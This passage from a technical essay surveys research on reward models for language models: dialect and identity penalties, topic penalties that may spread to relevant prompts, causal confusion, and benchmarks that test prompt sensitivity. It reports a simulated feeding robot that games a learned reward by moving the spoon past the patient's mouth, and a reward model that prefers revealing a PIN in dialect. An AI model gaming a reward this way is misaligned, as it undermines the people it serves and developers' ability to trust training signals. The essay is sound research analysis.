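Christian and colleagues looked for something similar in ten openly available reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violence. Another ranked "homosexuals" close to last, among fragments of computer code.

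The human ranking comes from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. This gap is better evidence of a wrongful penalty than the low score for "blacks", a noun that many people find offensive in itself.

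Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that identity groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected examples. If so, the original labels may have correctly marked hateful answers as rejected, and the reward model learned to penalise the group's name along with the hatred. But the researchers did not trace the scores to particular training examples. The website's visitors were not a representative sample, and they answered a different question from the one given to the models. Movva and colleagues note that it is unclear how results from one-word answers extend to ordinary prompts.

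Mire and colleagues tested longer texts. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, and used published rules to translate both prompts and answers into African American Language (also called AAE or AAVE). All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate at choosing the better answer, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the same question lacked the word "is".

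All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its translation into African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When the prompt was in African American Language too, the gap still ranged from 0.34 to 0.85, and for 13 models it was somewhat smaller than with the mainstream prompt. Changing the prompt's dialect therefore reduced the penalty modestly at most, so most of the penalty behaves like a main effect.

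The translations may be partly responsible. Speakers rated social media posts altered with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written the African American Language text, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, so they don't closely match a reward model's usual task. Still, the mixed result makes it unclear whether the models penalise the dialect or an awkward imitation of it.

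*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a later paper, also finds that reward models treat African American Language inconsistently. They score isolated tokens found only in the dialect above tokens found only in standard English, but they often penalise the dialect in full passages of reasoning, depending on the task and the model.

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ten series of open models, including the stage that trains the policy directly on preference data. They measured how much this training raised the likelihood of a reply in the user's dialect relative to a reply in standard English with the same content. They then subtracted the same quantity for a user of standard English, which cancels any effect common to both users and leaves only the part that depends on the prompt.

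In nine of the ten series, training favoured replies in African American Language slightly less when the user wrote in the dialect than when the user did not, which is the opposite of what sensitivity to relevance would produce. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, the researchers found that training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American Language and Singlish in all ten series. However, they devised this comparison after registering their plans, and the analysis they had originally specified gave a clear result in only two series.

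Dialect detectors flagged only 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts in two of the preference datasets, so a model has few examples of how to answer dialect speakers. But preference labels may not be the whole cause, because Kou and colleagues found a similar contrast in the earlier training stage, where models learn from example answers.

Whether replying in standard English is a fault depends on what the user wants. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly a fault, because a user's dialect should not make a reward model prefer the answer that gives away a PIN.

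### Before calling a penalty wrongful

A change in win rate does not by itself show that annotators or a reward model penalised the wrong thing. Many feature descriptions contain "instead of" or "rather than", so the penalty may be for what the answer lacked. The features also leave out much of what drives the labels in HH-RLHF, where they recover only 30% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% in LMArena.

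As with sustainability, a reader also needs to know how many of the prompts called for the behaviour. If many did and responses with it still lost, the cause is more likely to be taste or an undesirable label.

Developers also still have to check whether the trained reward model has the penalty and whether the preference data caused it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models' values differ systematically depending on the base model, the pretrained language model from which their training starts. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data. A developer can run a similar check by training two reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. If only one penalises a topic, the labels alone cannot explain the penalty.

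## Why an association can spread to prompts where the topic is relevant

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on Community Alignment and then uses it to score answers to a question about the environment. Whether the model still penalizes sustainability depends on what it can learn about such questions from the dataset's comparisons, and on how it generalizes where those comparisons don't determine how to score an answer.

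Take a matched pair of answers, one of which mentions a topic. Let s be 1 for the answer that mentions it and 0 for the other. Let R be 1 if the prompt is relevant to the topic and 0 if it is not. Relevance is a matter of degree, but two values are enough to show the problem. The part of the reward that comes from the topic is then

r = w·s + v·s·R

Mentioning the topic changes the reward by w on an irrelevant prompt and by w + v on a relevant one. A good reward model would have a negative w for sustainability, because digressions make answers worse, and a v large enough to make w + v positive. If v is zero, the model applies the full penalty even when the user has asked for environmental advice. The main effect b from earlier equals w + v·p, where p is the share of relevant prompts, so b is close to w when relevant prompts are rare.

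### What the comparisons can teach

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = (w + v·R) · (s(A) − s(B))

This difference is the log-odds that A wins, which the logistic function converts into a probability. A comparison provides information about v only if changing v would change this difference. On an irrelevant prompt, R is 0, so v has no effect. If both answers mention the topic, or neither does, s(A) − s(B) is 0, so the difference is 0 whatever v is. So only comparisons on relevant prompts where exactly one answer mentions the topic provide information about v. If a dataset has none, v = 0, v = 2 and v = −5 all fit it equally well. Adding a million comparisons on irrelevant prompts would make the estimate of w precise but would not help estimate v.

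Adding relevant prompts does not necessarily solve this. If a user asks how to make a small garden sustainable, all four answers will probably discuss sustainability, so the annotator's choice shows which advice is better, not whether an answer should cover the topic. Suppose 5% of prompts are relevant, but comparisons where only one answer mentions the topic are a fifth as common for them as for other prompts. Then only about 1% of such comparisons come from relevant prompts.

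Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make a more general version of this argument using causal inference, the study of how to determine what an intervention would change. They too note that a fixed amount added by the prompt cancels out of every comparison, but they argue that prompts rarely work this way. For example, a summary should usually be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the type of task changes how much conciseness is worth. Estimating such effects from the data alone requires every combination of prompt features and answer features to have some chance of appearing, a condition they call latent positivity. This condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because a reward model may still get a missing combination right if it has some other basis for doing so.

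Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with HH-RLHF shows what can happen when the training data lacks some combinations of prompt type and judging standard. Annotators judged one part of the dataset for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and the two parts contain different kinds of prompts. The experiment used a version with additional synthetic labels, so that each part also had labels for the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models that received the standard as an input, and varied how often it matched the usual kind of prompt. When the two always matched in training, the models did well on new matched examples, but their accuracy on mismatched examples was just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples.

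The models had all the inputs they needed but still could not work out the missing combination. However, the standard was only a 0 or a 1, and nothing in a language model's training text would indicate what that number should mean on a new kind of prompt. That text does include a lot about the environment and about people asking questions and getting answers, so the model may have a better basis for guessing how to treat sustainability on a relevant prompt.

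Even a dataset with the right comparisons may give a misleading v if annotators write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely to ask about niche topics and to favour answers full of jargon. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot about sustainability may be unusually keen to read about it. A v learned from their choices could be too high for a town official who has to write a sustainability plan but has no great interest in the subject.

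### An error that an ordinary test would barely register

An invented example shows how small the error can look. Suppose each comparison is between two answers that differ only in whether they mention a topic. The answer that mentions it wins 30% of the time on prompts where the topic is irrelevant and 70% of the time where it is relevant, and 5% of prompts are relevant. The correct model has w = −0.85, the log-odds of 30%, and v = 1.69, which raises the log-odds to +0.85 on relevant prompts.

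A model without the interaction has to use the same number for every prompt. Its best fit is the average win rate, 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%, or log-odds of −0.75. It therefore always gives the higher score to the answer that leaves the topic out.

| | Model without the interaction | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted win rate of a mention, irrelevant prompts | 32% | 30% |
| Predicted win rate of a mention, relevant prompts | 32% | 70% |
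| Accuracy on irrelevant prompts | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on relevant prompts | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy on all prompts | 68% | 70% |

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out data, meaning comparisons from the same dataset that they kept out of training. Here the faulty model scores 68%, and the developer cannot know that 70% was possible. The average loss is also similar, at 0.627 against 0.611. Yet the faulty model usually makes the wrong choice on relevant prompts.

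In a real dataset the error would be even harder to notice, because most pairs do not differ in the topic. If the invented figures applied to the 13% of Community Alignment pairs in which the sustainability feature was active, and the models did equally well on the rest, the error would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.26 points. For comparison, Movva and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on Community Alignment, and they treated the difference between the larger model's accuracy of 68.7% and the smaller model's 68.6% as no real improvement.

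Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same kind of gap when they varied the correlation between two features of answers, truthfulness and instruction-following. They trained reward models on synthetic preferences that depended on both, then tested them on two sets of new examples, one with the same correlation as in training and one with a negative correlation. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on the first set, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on the second. The experiment involved two features of the answer rather than an answer and its prompt, but here too an ordinary held-out test would not have shown most of the damage.

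The invented data contain enough information to estimate v. Among 1,000 comparisons, about 50 would come from relevant prompts, and the answer with the mention would win about 35 of them. A regression given s and R would estimate v at about 1.7, with a standard error of about 0.3. But a reward model receives only text. It has to pick out this combination of prompt and answer from the many others that might matter, and learning it would reduce the average loss by only 0.016. So the model may not learn the interaction even when the data could reveal it.

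### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general problem in machine learning. Models with different values of v are an example because, if the data has no informative comparisons, no test on the same kind of data can tell them apart.

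Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, credit Geirhos and colleagues (2020) with the observation that models often use shortcuts in the training data instead of learning the intended task. In one of their own set-ups, restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" tend to have a sentiment score of 3 or 4 in the training data, and the relationship is reversed in the test data. A model that relies on the word will do well in training and badly in the test. A reward model could similarly learn to treat any mention of sustainability as a sign that an answer is off topic, instead of judging whether it is. However, the researchers designed these data to produce the failure, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary preference data.

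Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in reward models for simulated robots. Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies a good outcome for its cause. The researchers defined a true reward for each task, used it to label pairs of robot movements, and trained a reward model on 52,326 labeled pairs. They then trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true one.

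In one task, a robot had to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face, where moving it towards the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement towards the head, but not that the robot should stop at the mouth. It was correct on 97.6% of the test comparisons, but the robot trained with it could get a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. That robot succeeded in 60% of its attempts, compared with 99% for the robot trained with the true reward.

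This resembles the problem with v. In the feeding task, moving the spoon towards the head is good when the spoon is in front of the mouth and bad when it is behind it, but almost all the data came from one side. Tien and colleagues tried removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward. This helped greatly in a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, but not in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which was needed to predict the reward.

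The same difficulty arises when researchers sort features into those that should affect the reward and those that should not. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues argue that a robust reward model should be insensitive to non-causal features such as length. Applying that standard to a topic such as sustainability would force both w and w + v to be zero, which is unsuitable for the reason given earlier about bold type.

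### What decides the outcome when the data do not

One influence is a bias toward simple rules. A reward model with v = 0 needs only a rule about the answer, while a model with the interaction also has to relate the answer to the prompt. Tien and colleagues suspected that such a bias explained why their reward model failed on the hardest task, in which a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Success depended on several measurements at once, each of which mattered only in some circumstances, but the reward model seemed to rely on correlations with a few of them. More data, a larger network and perfectly accurate labels did not solve the problem. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

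That result also shows that how a model represents its inputs matters. The reward model had all the measurements it needed to tell whether the robot had scratched, but it did not combine them correctly. These were small networks trained from scratch, but a reward model for chatbots starts from a language model that may already represent whether an answer addresses the question.

To calculate how much this could matter, we can remove all the relevant prompts from the invented example, which leaves v undetermined. We assume the reward model's score is a weighted sum of a few inputs, with all the weights starting at zero. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which changes a weight only if doing so would improve predictions on the training data.

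If the inputs are s and s·R, the second is always zero in training, so its weight v stays at zero. The model learns the full penalty on s and applies all of it to relevant prompts, where it predicts that a mention will win only 30% of the time. If the inputs are instead "mentions the topic when nobody asked" and "mentions the topic when somebody asked", the model can express the same rules as before. But the penalty now falls only on the unwanted mention, and the weight on the wanted mention stays at zero, so the model predicts 50% on relevant prompts. The training data, learning method and fit to the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of inputs.

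A real network may well represent both the topic and the fact that the mention is unwanted. If it represents them equally strongly, each takes on half of the penalty. On a relevant prompt, only the topic's half applies, and the predicted win rate is 40%. If the signal for an unwanted mention is twice as strong as the topic signal, it takes on four fifths of the penalty, and the predicted win rate rises to 46%. The association can therefore spread partially, to an extent that depends on how strongly the network represents each thing before reward training begins.

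The usual reward model design resembles this calculation in one respect. According to Yang and colleagues, developers start from a language model and add a small component, typically a single linear layer, that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score. They warn that such a model can inherit irrelevant signals from the representation and amplify them. But training usually changes the language model as well, so the starting representation influences the result but doesn't determine it.

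*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, reward misgeneralization, in which reward models fail to generalise from their training data. The paper notes that reward models may learn different things from the same human feedback, which can lead them to rely on features such as length. Two developers could therefore train on the same comparisons and get reward models that treat a relevant mention of sustainability differently.

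### How much the prompt helps prediction

A model is more likely to learn interactions if knowing the prompt improves its predictions. Movva and colleagues tested whether it does with logistic regressions on embeddings. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a regression gives answer A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

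The average AUC was 0.717 when the regression used only the answers, 0.722 when it also used the prompt, and 0.726 when it included interaction terms for how prompt and answer combine. The larger gain on HH-RLHF mentioned earlier, from 0.647 to 0.674, also came from the interaction terms. Adding the prompt without them did not help there (0.645), which fits the earlier point that a prompt matters only through interactions.

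These small gains give some support to the worry that an association will spread to prompts where the topic is relevant. If a model can predict most choices without considering the prompt, training puts little pressure on it to learn when a topic is relevant. But the gains do not show that a reward model ignores the prompt.

The regressions used fixed embeddings from a pretrained, general-purpose model. A fine-tuned reward model processes the prompt and answer together, and its whole network can be adjusted to the task. On Community Alignment, such a model reached an AUC of 0.769, compared with 0.711 for a regression on the answers' embeddings and 0.715 for one that also used the prompt. The improvement may come partly from better use of the prompt and partly from details in the answers that the embeddings miss. This comparison cannot separate the two effects, but fine-tuning a second reward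 model on the same answers without the prompts could.

An average over a whole dataset also barely reflects what happens on rare prompts. In the invented example, learning the interaction raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.70 among pairs that differ in the topic. If those pairs were 13% of a dataset, the overall gain would probably be only a few thousandths. Learning an interaction that completely reverses the right choice on relevant prompts could therefore produce average gains as small as those Movva and colleagues found.

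They suggest that the prompt also adds little because answers often reveal what the user asked. An answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" makes the request fairly clear, and one that begins "Here are some low-impact outfits for your event" suggests that the user wanted low-impact clothes. A reward model might use such openings to judge relevance without relying much on the prompt. This would often work, but it could fail when an answer presents an unrequested topic as though the user had asked for it.

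### The case that the model learns "off-topic" instead

The strongest reason to doubt that the penalty will spread is that the reward model may learn to penalize off-topic answers rather than sustainability itself. The language model it starts from was trained on many questions with good and bad answers, and probably already represents the difference between an unwanted lecture and requested advice. If so, the tuxedo comparison is an easy example of that difference, and reward training only has to attach a lower score to the unwanted lecture.

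The preference data contain plenty of evidence for a general rule against going off-topic. Movva and colleagues found only two preferences that were consistent across datasets, one for structured formatting and one for direct, on-topic answers. In Community Alignment, the feature for direct, practical answers that do not turn the question into a wider critique was active in 24% of pairs, nearly twice as many as the sustainability feature. A rule against going off-topic could also explain much of the penalties on community ties, technology and economics, whereas a model that learned about topics individually would need a separate penalty for each. So a preference for simple rules does not necessarily make a reward model penalise sustainability where it is relevant. Penalising the topic is the simpler rule for the sustainability comparisons alone, but a rule that favours answering the question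 may be simpler for the whole dataset.

A reward model can learn to reward sustainability answers on relevant prompts even if the dataset has no informative comparisons of that kind. Suppose that users who ask about cooking prefer answers about cooking, and users who ask about football prefer answers about football. From these comparisons, a model can learn the general rule that users prefer answers about the topic they asked about, and apply it to sustainability without any examples of people choosing a sustainability answer. In the formula, the model gets v for sustainability from other topics. The argument that v is undetermined assumes that each topic has its own v, so it does not apply to a model that treats relevance as a general property.

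Even if a reward model can recognise whether a topic is relevant, its reward may not depend on that. In the sustainability comparisons, responses about sustainability are usually also off-topic, so each feature could receive part of the penalty. Comparisons about other topics shift weight towards a general penalty for off-topic content, but they may not remove all of the penalty on sustainability itself.

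The penalties in Community Alignment also differ in size, at about 0.41 log-odds for community ties and 0.71 for sustainability (calculated from the win-rate changes). If a general dislike of digressions accounts for 0.41 of each penalty, 0.30 of the sustainability penalty is left to explain. The digressions about sustainability may have been more blatant, in which case the general dislike could still explain the whole penalty. But if the model attaches the extra 0.30 to the topic itself, an answer about sustainability that should win 70% of the time on a relevant prompt would win only about 63%.

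The preference for direct answers may also be more about style than relevance. Movva and colleagues found the feature by comparing answers without their prompts, so a reward model could learn to score concrete, practical writing highly whether or not it answers the question. Such a model would give a high score to a list of low-impact fabrics under almost any prompt about clothes. It might also give a low score to a thoughtful answer to the question of whether buying new clothes is ethical, because that answer has to discuss a principle.

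A reward model built on a capable language model seems more likely to learn a mixture of these rules than any one of them alone. The association would spread completely only if the model ignored relevance, which helps explain choices about many topics. For it not to spread at all, the model would have to put zero weight on the topic itself, and the sustainability comparisons don't ensure that. This is a judgment based on the structure of the problem, since none of these experiments measured the effect of a relevant sustainability mention in a trained reward model.

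### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about matched pairs. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the reward model follows one rule. The table shows how the model's score should change when an answer adds the material described.

| What the reward model has learned | Sustainability in an answer about a formal outfit | Sustainability in an answer about low-impact clothes | Football in an answer about a formal outfit |
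|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability makes an answer worse | Falls | Falls by a similar amount | No change |
| Going off-topic makes an answer worse, and addressing the request makes it better | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Putting principles before practical help makes an answer worse | Falls if the addition moralises | Falls if the addition moralises | Little change if the addition does not moralise |
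| A mixture of a topic penalty and an off-topic penalty | Falls | Rises less than it should, or falls | Falls, but by less than for sustainability |

If mentioning sustainability raises the reward on a prompt where it is relevant, the model does not apply the same penalty everywhere, but part of the penalty may still have spread to that prompt. A researcher could test for this by comparing sustainability with a topic that annotators did not penalise, such as durability. If users asked for durable clothes in one set of prompts and low-impact clothes in another, answers that met the request should gain about the same reward in each set. A consistently smaller gain for sustainability would suggest that part of the penalty had spread.

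Writing style would have to be the same in both sets, because otherwise a penalty on moralising could look like a penalty on the topic. The researcher would also need people's choices on the same pairs, to check that a smaller gain for sustainability did not simply reflect those people's own preferences.

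## Tests of whether trained reward models take the prompt into account

A researcher can test whether a reward model takes the prompt into account without looking inside the model. The researcher keeps two answers fixed, changes the prompt so that the better answer becomes the worse one, and checks whether the model's ranking of them reverses. A reward model that has learned only main effects will rank the two answers the same way whatever the prompt.

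### Four answers, and a prompt to suit each

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark on this idea. They took ordinary prompts from public datasets and had language models write four answers to each, every one in a different style. Each style combines five properties: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and how tightly the answer is organised. Each property has five levels, and any two styles for a prompt had to differ by at least eight levels in total.

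A language model then read the four answers together and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best choice. In one case, all four answers defined armed robbery. The model matched a terse, highly formal answer with a prompt about preparing legal documents for a criminal case, and a long, chatty one with a prompt about explaining the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt, for a total of twelve prompts per set of four answers. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

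The reward model scores all four answers under each prompt, and Zhou and Li report three measures. Pairwise accuracy is how often the intended answer outscores one of the others. Best-of-four accuracy is how often it outscores all three. Consistency is how often the three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of all four answers.

A reward model that ignores the prompt gets the same scores as guessing, 50% for pairwise accuracy and 25% for best-of-four accuracy. It ranks the same answer first under all four prompts, and that answer is right for only one of them. A general preference for long answers, for example, can't raise the score, because the longest answer is wrong under the other three prompts. The design therefore cancels main effects, and a model can reliably beat 25% only if its ranking changes with the prompt.

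| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Median of the 24 set-ups tested | 60.6% | 37.0% | 46.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

The first two rows follow from the definitions, and the medians come from the published scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a conventional reward model that gives each answer a single score. Qwen3-235B is a much larger general-purpose language model used as a judge. Both choose the intended answer about half the time, twice the rate of a model that ignores the prompt.

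Each pair of answers appears under two kinds of prompt, one written for each answer. A model with 70% pairwise accuracy must get at least 40% of pairs right under both. If it gets exactly 40% right under both, it prefers the same answer under both prompts in the other 60%, because its general preference between the two styles (a main effect) outweighs the effect of the prompt (an interaction). For the median set-up, the minimum share of pairs right under both is only 21%.

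Two of the low scores are easy to misread. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when asked to grade each answer from 1 to 10, had a best-of-four accuracy of 9.6%. It may not have preferred the wrong answers, since whole-number grades often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. RM-Mistral-7B, a conventional reward model, scored 25.2% overall, but its rankings look more like noise than the result of ignoring the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 25% on each type of task, and this one ranged from 23.6% to 26.5%.

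High consistency can also be misleading, because a model can achieve it most reliably by ignoring the prompt. Zhou and Li tested two policies trained by direct preference optimization, which yields an implicit reward for each answer. The policies' consistency was 56% and 59%, about the same as the best reward model's, but their best-of-four accuracy was only 30% and 31%.

### What a test of style can show about topics

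RMGAP shows that current reward models use the prompt, but often not enough to override a general preference. It is unclear whether the same is true of a topic, because some differences between the two cases suggest that it is and others suggest that it isn't.

A request for a topic is usually easier to recognise than a request for a style. Someone who asks for low-impact clothes uses words that will probably recur in a good answer, while someone preparing legal documents only implies how long the answer should be. Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning tasks were hard for the models because mathematical answers leave little room for differences in style, so some failures may come from pairs of answers that barely differed. A reward model might therefore do better with topics. But RMGAP has no penalty as strong as the one on sustainability in Community Alignment, so a reward model trained on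 Community Alignment would have a stronger learned association to overcome.

It is also unclear how well people would score. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and decided which answer suited which prompt. Zhou and Li checked a random fifth of the sets by hand. If people would often disagree with the intended choice, a score of 49% is less of a failure than it seems.

An average score also mixes cases where the prompt calls for the answer the model already prefers with cases where the model has to go against its preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) separates the two for language models that act as judges. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred without a stated criterion, then gave it a criterion in words and compared its choices with human annotations. When the annotated choice conflicted with the judge's original preference, accuracy was lower by an average of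 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Part of that drop is probably due to difficulty, because the comparisons a judge gets wrong without a criterion are likely to include the harder ones. Still, the split is the right one for sustainability, because only prompts where sustainability matters can show whether a penalty on the topic has spread to them.

### Replacing the prompt at random

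In a simpler test, Mao and colleagues took pairs of answers from two datasets on which the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B had been trained, and calculated the gap between the two answers' scores under the original prompt. They then replaced that prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so an answer that had won by a wide margin under its own prompt tended to win by a similar margin under an unrelated one.

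They argue that training allows this because nearly every comparison in a dataset involves a different pair of answers, so the model can reduce its loss by learning what winning answers look like, without learning which prompts they suit. The tested pairs came from the training data, so the model may also have memorised some of them, and its reward gaps on new answers could depend more on the prompt.

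The result is weaker evidence against the reward models than it first appears. Both answers are usually off-topic under a random prompt, so it isn't obvious what the gap should be. If one answer is clear and the other is garbled, it is reasonable to prefer the clear one whatever the question. An average over random prompts could also hide a few prompts under which the preference reversed. In the tuxedo comparison, a random replacement might be a question about tax or football, which wouldn't show which answer the model would prefer when someone asks for clothes with a low environmental impact.

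The same paper is the source of the division between prompt-free and prompt-related reward described earlier, and it gives a way to calculate the two parts. Let Δr(x) be the first answer's lead over the second under prompt x. The prompt-free part of the lead is the number d for which

E[σ(Δr(x) − d)] = 1/2

where E is an average over prompts, with more weight on those more likely to have produced both answers. The left-hand side falls as d rises, so a computer can find d by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another model.

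Suppose only two prompts could have produced the answers, and the first answer scores 3 points higher than the second under one prompt but 1 point lower under the other. If the prompts have equal weight, d is 1, and the prompt-related parts are +2 and −2. If the first prompt has 95% of the weight, d rises to about 2.9. Nearly all of the first answer's lead under the common prompt then counts as prompt-free, even though the reward model still prefers the second answer under the rare prompt. A large prompt-free part therefore doesn't prove that a model is insensitive to relevance, because the dataset may simply contain few prompts that would reveal the sensitivity.

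### Audits of the features that move the score

These two tests show whether rankings change with the prompt, but not which features are responsible. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured features directly in two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both models were trained on three datasets about summaries, web answers and instructions. One was also trained on HH-RLHF, so comparing the two shows what that dataset added.

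GPT-4 Turbo labelled the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changes the reward when the others stay the same, which they call the feature's imprint. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless text scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference data can therefore reverse an association a model learned earlier.

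The regression gives each prompt its own constant to allow for differences between prompts, but as the earlier algebra showed, this constant doesn't affect which answer wins. Each feature has only one coefficient for the whole dataset, so an imprint, such as the −34 points for sustainability, is an average across prompts. For example, training on HH-RLHF raised the reward for refusals, but a single coefficient can't show whether the model rewards refusing to help with a burglary or refusing in general.

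After training, the reward model still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs. That included 8% of pairs on which the earlier model had agreed with the annotators. Some of these errors may be due to incorrect labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but only 34% of those that both got wrong. It also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs, which suggests that many of the annotators' choices were close calls.

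Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a slightly different tone. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. When a chosen answer became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. Because the rewriting was meant to preserve the meaning, this is better evidence that tone itself affects the score than a correlation in the original data would be.

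*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits as its main test of why a reward model scored one answer above another. A language model first proposes an explanation for the difference, such as that the reward model favours answers that explain things in steps. A second language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

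The researchers tested three reward models on 300 new pairs each. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations, 35% to 38% passed in both directions. When smaller language models that had learned from earlier edits proposed them, 38% to 48% passed. Random changes in reward would pass both tests about a quarter of the time if the two edits were independent. Most plausible explanations of a reward model's preference failed at least one test, though faulty rewriting could account for some of the failures.

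The edits also provide evidence on whether reward models learn a general rule against going off-topic. The researchers found a recurring preference in RM-Mistral-7B for answers that address the request plainly and avoid digressions. But when they looked for potential biases in the same model, they found a preference for answers that add related applications the user didn't ask about. In their example, someone asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the expanded answer adds that precision and recall are also worth considering. Both findings can be true if the model penalises some digressions but rewards those that make an answer look thorough.

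All three reward models did worst on the off-topic category of RewardHackBench, which also suggests that the rule is unreliable. Before any corrective training, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 54% on this category, RM-Mistral-7B 47% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B 69%, while their overall scores were between 70% and 77%. If each item is a choice between two answers, the first two models were close to guessing. This weakens the argument that a general penalty on digressions would keep a penalty on sustainability from spreading. RM-Mistral-7B's overall score also makes it less likely that the model produces only noise, so its result on RMGAP may have to do with how that test was run.

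Another way to audit a reward model is to build it so that people can interpret its features. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the upper layers of a language model with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find differences between answers. The reward is then a weighted sum of the active features, with one weight per feature. One feature responds to technical and mathematical content, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

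In such a model, a developer could look for one feature that responds to any mention of the environment and another that responds only to unrequested environmental advice. Although each feature has a single weight, the effect of an answer's content on the score can still depend on the prompt, because the model computes the features from both together. If the general feature has the negative weight, the penalty will also apply when the environment is relevant to the prompt, unless other features offset it.

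### What the base model contributes

Some of a reward model's associations come from pretraining rather than preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten public reward models on 54 versions of a question asking for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word. It compared the scores the models gave to words that psychologists had sorted by theme. For the greatest thing, models based on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models based on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than the Llama-based models did.

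When the question asked for the worst thing, the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models on friendship words reversed. It therefore depended on the prompt, as it should if a model values friendship. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference ran the same way for both questions. For example, Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both for the best thing and for the worst. That part of the inherited difference behaves like a main effect. The same reward models can evidently respond to the prompt for one theme and much less for another, so a good result on one topic is weak evidence about other topics.

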